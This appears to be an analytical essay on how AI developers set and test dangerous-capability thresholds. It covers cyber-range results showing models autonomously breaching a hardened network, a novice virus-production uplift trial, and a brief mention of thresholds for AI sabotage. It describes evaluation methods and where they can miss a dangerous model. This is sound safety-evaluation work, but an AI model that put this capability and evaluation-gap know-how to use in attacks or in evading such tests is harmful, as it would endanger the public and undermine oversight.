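| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | What counts as reasonably hardened |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal, in either case unaided | "Many", "hardened" and "novel" |
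| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Which attackers, and how much help |

Anthropic has gone furthest in defining its terms for new types of weapon. Its footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

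Whether a model meets a threshold can depend entirely on how people read a loosely worded definition. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic reworded it in April because people could read it as doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. By Anthropic's later estimates, Claude Mythos Preview made staff about four times as productive without doubling the rate of progress, so it would meet the threshold only if the threshold referred to productivity.

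### How exam boards set a pass mark

Exam boards have the same problem once they have ranked their candidates. A common solution, especially for professional licences, is the Angoff method, which the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. Each judge imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass, and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of the estimates is the judge's pass mark, and the board averages these pass marks. Boards often let the judges discuss their estimates, look at real candidates' results and then revise.

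Two judges might each set a pass mark for a five-question test by estimating the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly, then adding the estimates. One might estimate 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, for a pass mark of 3.0, and the other 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, for a pass mark of 2.4. The judges agree on which questions are harder and would accept the same ranking of candidates by score, but they disagree about how good a barely competent candidate is. On a test of 100 similar questions, their pass marks would be 60 and 48, so a candidate who scored 50 would fail with the first judge and pass with the second.

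None of the definitions in the table specifies a score on any test. To use the method to set one for AI, a panel of security specialists would have to imagine a model that only just needs stronger safeguards and estimate its chance of success at each task in a test. Their estimates would rest on much less experience than those of medical examiners, who have worked for years with barely competent junior doctors, because security specialists have never worked with a model that everyone agreed was barely dangerous.

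The panel would also have to decide which result counts. *The Last Ones* is a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 and no full completion. Mythos Preview ranks higher on both measures, but which models pass depends on the pass mark. Both pass if the mark is half the steps on average, only Mythos Preview passes if it is one full completion, and neither passes if it is full completion in most attempts.

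Whether a threshold should require a single success or success in most attempts depends on the threat. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, which is a reason to count a single success. If the first failed attempt would alert the victim, requiring success in most attempts makes more sense.

### Tests that are easier or harder than the threshold

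A test needn't sit exactly at the threshold to be useful. Suppose that a single ability matters, that the threshold is at level *t*, and that passing a test takes ability *u*. If evaluators have brought out the model's best performance, the results mean this:

| | Model fails | Model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Test easier than the threshold (*u* < *t*) | Below the threshold | Could be on either side |
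| Test harder than the threshold (*u* > *t*) | Could be on either side | Above the threshold |

An easy test can show that a weak model is below the threshold, but it stops being useful once models pass it. Passing a hard test can show that a model is dangerous, but failing one doesn't show that it is below the threshold. To use either kind, evaluators need to know whether the test is easier or harder than the threshold, and words like "hardened" and "significantly" don't make that clear.

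### A network with no planted way in

The strongest recent evidence from a direct trial comes from Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range the UK's AI Security Institute has built. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The builders of earlier ranges had left a weak route for models to find. In Zero Energy, a model has to discover its own way through a network with a security design that experts have reviewed, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

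*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an unrelated fault. The models received a goal and no human help. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

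Luck can't explain a result like this. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. The uncertainty is about the conditions:

- The evaluators had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result concerns what the models can do and not what the public versions will do.
- Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching or responding.
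- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended, although they still had no login details.
- One built-in Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

Most of these made the task easier than a real break-in, though a small network also offers fewer ways in. The institute treats the result as a lower bound on the models' abilities, because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance might improve it.

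On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it immediately tightened security around the model. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Directed by experts, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

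That evidence bears mainly on the part of the definition about unknown flaws in "many" systems. A browser and an operating system are important targets, but it is debatable whether two systems count as many. Zero Energy bears on the other part, about a novel attack from start to finish. Thesis9 reports that the institute considers its results to support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly on that point. Since meeting either part is enough, evidence on both makes a stronger case than more evidence on just one would have.

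Whether the Astra models are above the threshold depends on the definition of "hardened", which is disputed. If a hardened target must include people watching for intruders, Zero Energy was easier than the threshold, and 23 successes in 23 completed runs don't show whether the models are above it. If a professionally reviewed design is enough, the models are above it. More runs would not resolve this dispute. The institute plans to test a start from outside the network and a start with a foothold separately, which will show how much the setup error mattered. Testing on a range with active defenders would do more to resolve the dispute.

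On balance, the Critical rating seems right. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention active defenders, and a developer that waits for evidence that a model can succeed against a fully staffed company network probably won't get it before a real attack.

The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. If Zero Energy is harder than the threshold, failing it doesn't show that a model is below the threshold, even with perfect elicitation. OpenAI had placed Sol at High, below Critical, but it based that rating on its own evidence.

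A different choice of tasks could also have given a less dramatic picture. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an AI security firm compared the same two generations on challenges that involve real software and hardware:

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular and the institute agree that Astra is ahead. But if the pass mark were a third of the Hard challenges, Astra would pass and Sol would fail, and if it were a single Elite challenge, both would fail. Astra also did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so people may be poor judges of what is difficult for AI models. That would be a problem for any panel using Angoff's method, because its judges would have to estimate difficulty for a candidate unlike any they have met.

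### Novices in a biology laboratory

For biological weapons, most developers worry about what a person can do with a model, and the best way to measure this is to give some people a model and others none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models of the time, without safety filters, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

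The main outcome was whether people completed a core set of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which was not a significant difference. None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either, although people with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% versus 55%).

The trial can't rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished that it could hardly have detected a moderate effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, from about 6.6% to 12% of participants, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages they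 tracked.

The trial is evidence against very large effects from those models for those participants. It also showed a gap between test scores and practical help, since leading models were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but they requested the right ones at about the same rate.

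Applying the result to the models of late 2026 takes a further premise:

1. Mid-2025 models gave novices at most modest help.
2. Newer models give novices no more help than those did.
3. Therefore newer models give at most modest help.

Nothing in the trial supports the second premise. Newer models rank far above the old ones, and clearing a lower-ranked model doesn't clear the models above it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. They note that newer specialised systems make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences and that users are becoming more skilled. The trial is still a good reason not to infer large gains in the laboratory from higher benchmark scores alone. There was a gap between benchmark scores and laboratory gains in 2025, and only another trial can show how much of it remains.

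Even after a perfect new trial, people could still disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold. The participants would fit Anthropic's description of people with basic technical backgrounds, but the tasks might not fit the rest of the definition. The 2025 trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work. Because the trial was easier than the real project, its low completion rate suggests that most novices with mid-2025 models were far from able to complete the whole project.

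The number of participants who counted as successful also depended on the pass mark, which the researchers set by judgement. After the trial, they lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. They did not yet know which participants had used AI, so they can't have made the change to favour one group.

"Significantly help" in Anthropic's definition can't mean statistically significant help, because that depends on how many people take part. With enough participants, a trivial improvement would be statistically significant, while a 1.4-fold increase in the chance of a catastrophe could matter a great deal even if a trial this size would usually miss it. Averages may also be the wrong measure, because a few unusually persistent or talented users, the ones a safety team worries about, could gain much more than the typical participant.

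The choice of baseline also affects whether a model crosses a threshold. Without a baseline, the internet would look as dangerous as AI, because slightly more people finished the core tasks with the internet alone than with AI. But a baseline that keeps up with technology can understate the danger. If evaluators compare each new model with the best one anyone can already download, each may add only a little help while the total keeps rising. Anthropic avoids this for new types of weapon by fixing the baseline at 2023, but its definition for known types of weapon has no date.

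### When experts have to decide

Where direct trials are too dangerous or too slow, experts judge the level from whatever evidence they have. The biology trial provides a rare check on such judgements. In a survey beforehand, biologists, other specialists and forecasters with good track records predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The first figure was nearly twice the real one, and the second was about five times the real one. The respondents were making the same kind of estimate as Angoff's judges, and they overestimated both the novices' ability and the help from AI.

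Anthropic had a different difficulty in February 2026, when ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job had become harder and more subjective. We should expect this as models improve. Failing a research task that is easier than the job is good evidence that a model can't do the job, but passing it isn't evidence that the model can. Once a model passes most of the available tasks, the judgment therefore depends mostly on opinions about what the job involves.

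A survey of staff depends on a choice of task and a pass mark, as a test does, but each expert sets them privately. Two researchers could agree on everything Opus 4.6 had done and still disagree about whether it could replace a new colleague, because one thinks mainly of writing code and the other of noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. Because these choices are private, the disagreement is harder to find than it would be in a published test.

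One solution is to strengthen safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI tightened security in August because it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it decided that Astra had reached it. The thresholds in Anthropic's current policy no longer include the entry-level researcher. For misaligned AI, the test is instead whether it is "plausible" that widely trusted systems could carry out serious sabotage. People who disagree about whether a model can do something may well agree that it plausibly can. This approach will become more expensive as tests become too easy, because more models will fall into the doubtful range and need the stronger safeguards.

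In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for new types of biological weapon. Nobody can responsibly test that ability directly, so evaluators use harmless substitutes, like the protein design exercise that Anthropic gave to Claude Opus 5. They then judge whether the results match the work of a kind of specialist that numbers only a few hundred worldwide. Anthropic had also reworded this threshold in May, so a judgment from November and one from the spring may not refer to the same threshold.

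Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests of this kind would detect a step change in advance. The two opinions are compatible, because a method can be right about one model and still miss the first dangerous one. If ten models in a row are below the threshold and a panel clears them all, its record is perfect whether it would spot 95% of dangerous models or none.

Developers could learn more by testing the panel with real specialists' work, presented as a new model's output, to see whether the panel flags it. If it didn't, its earlier clearances would deserve little trust. Even if it did, the exercises might still fail to bring out what a model can do, and the panel would then never see the work that should be flagged.
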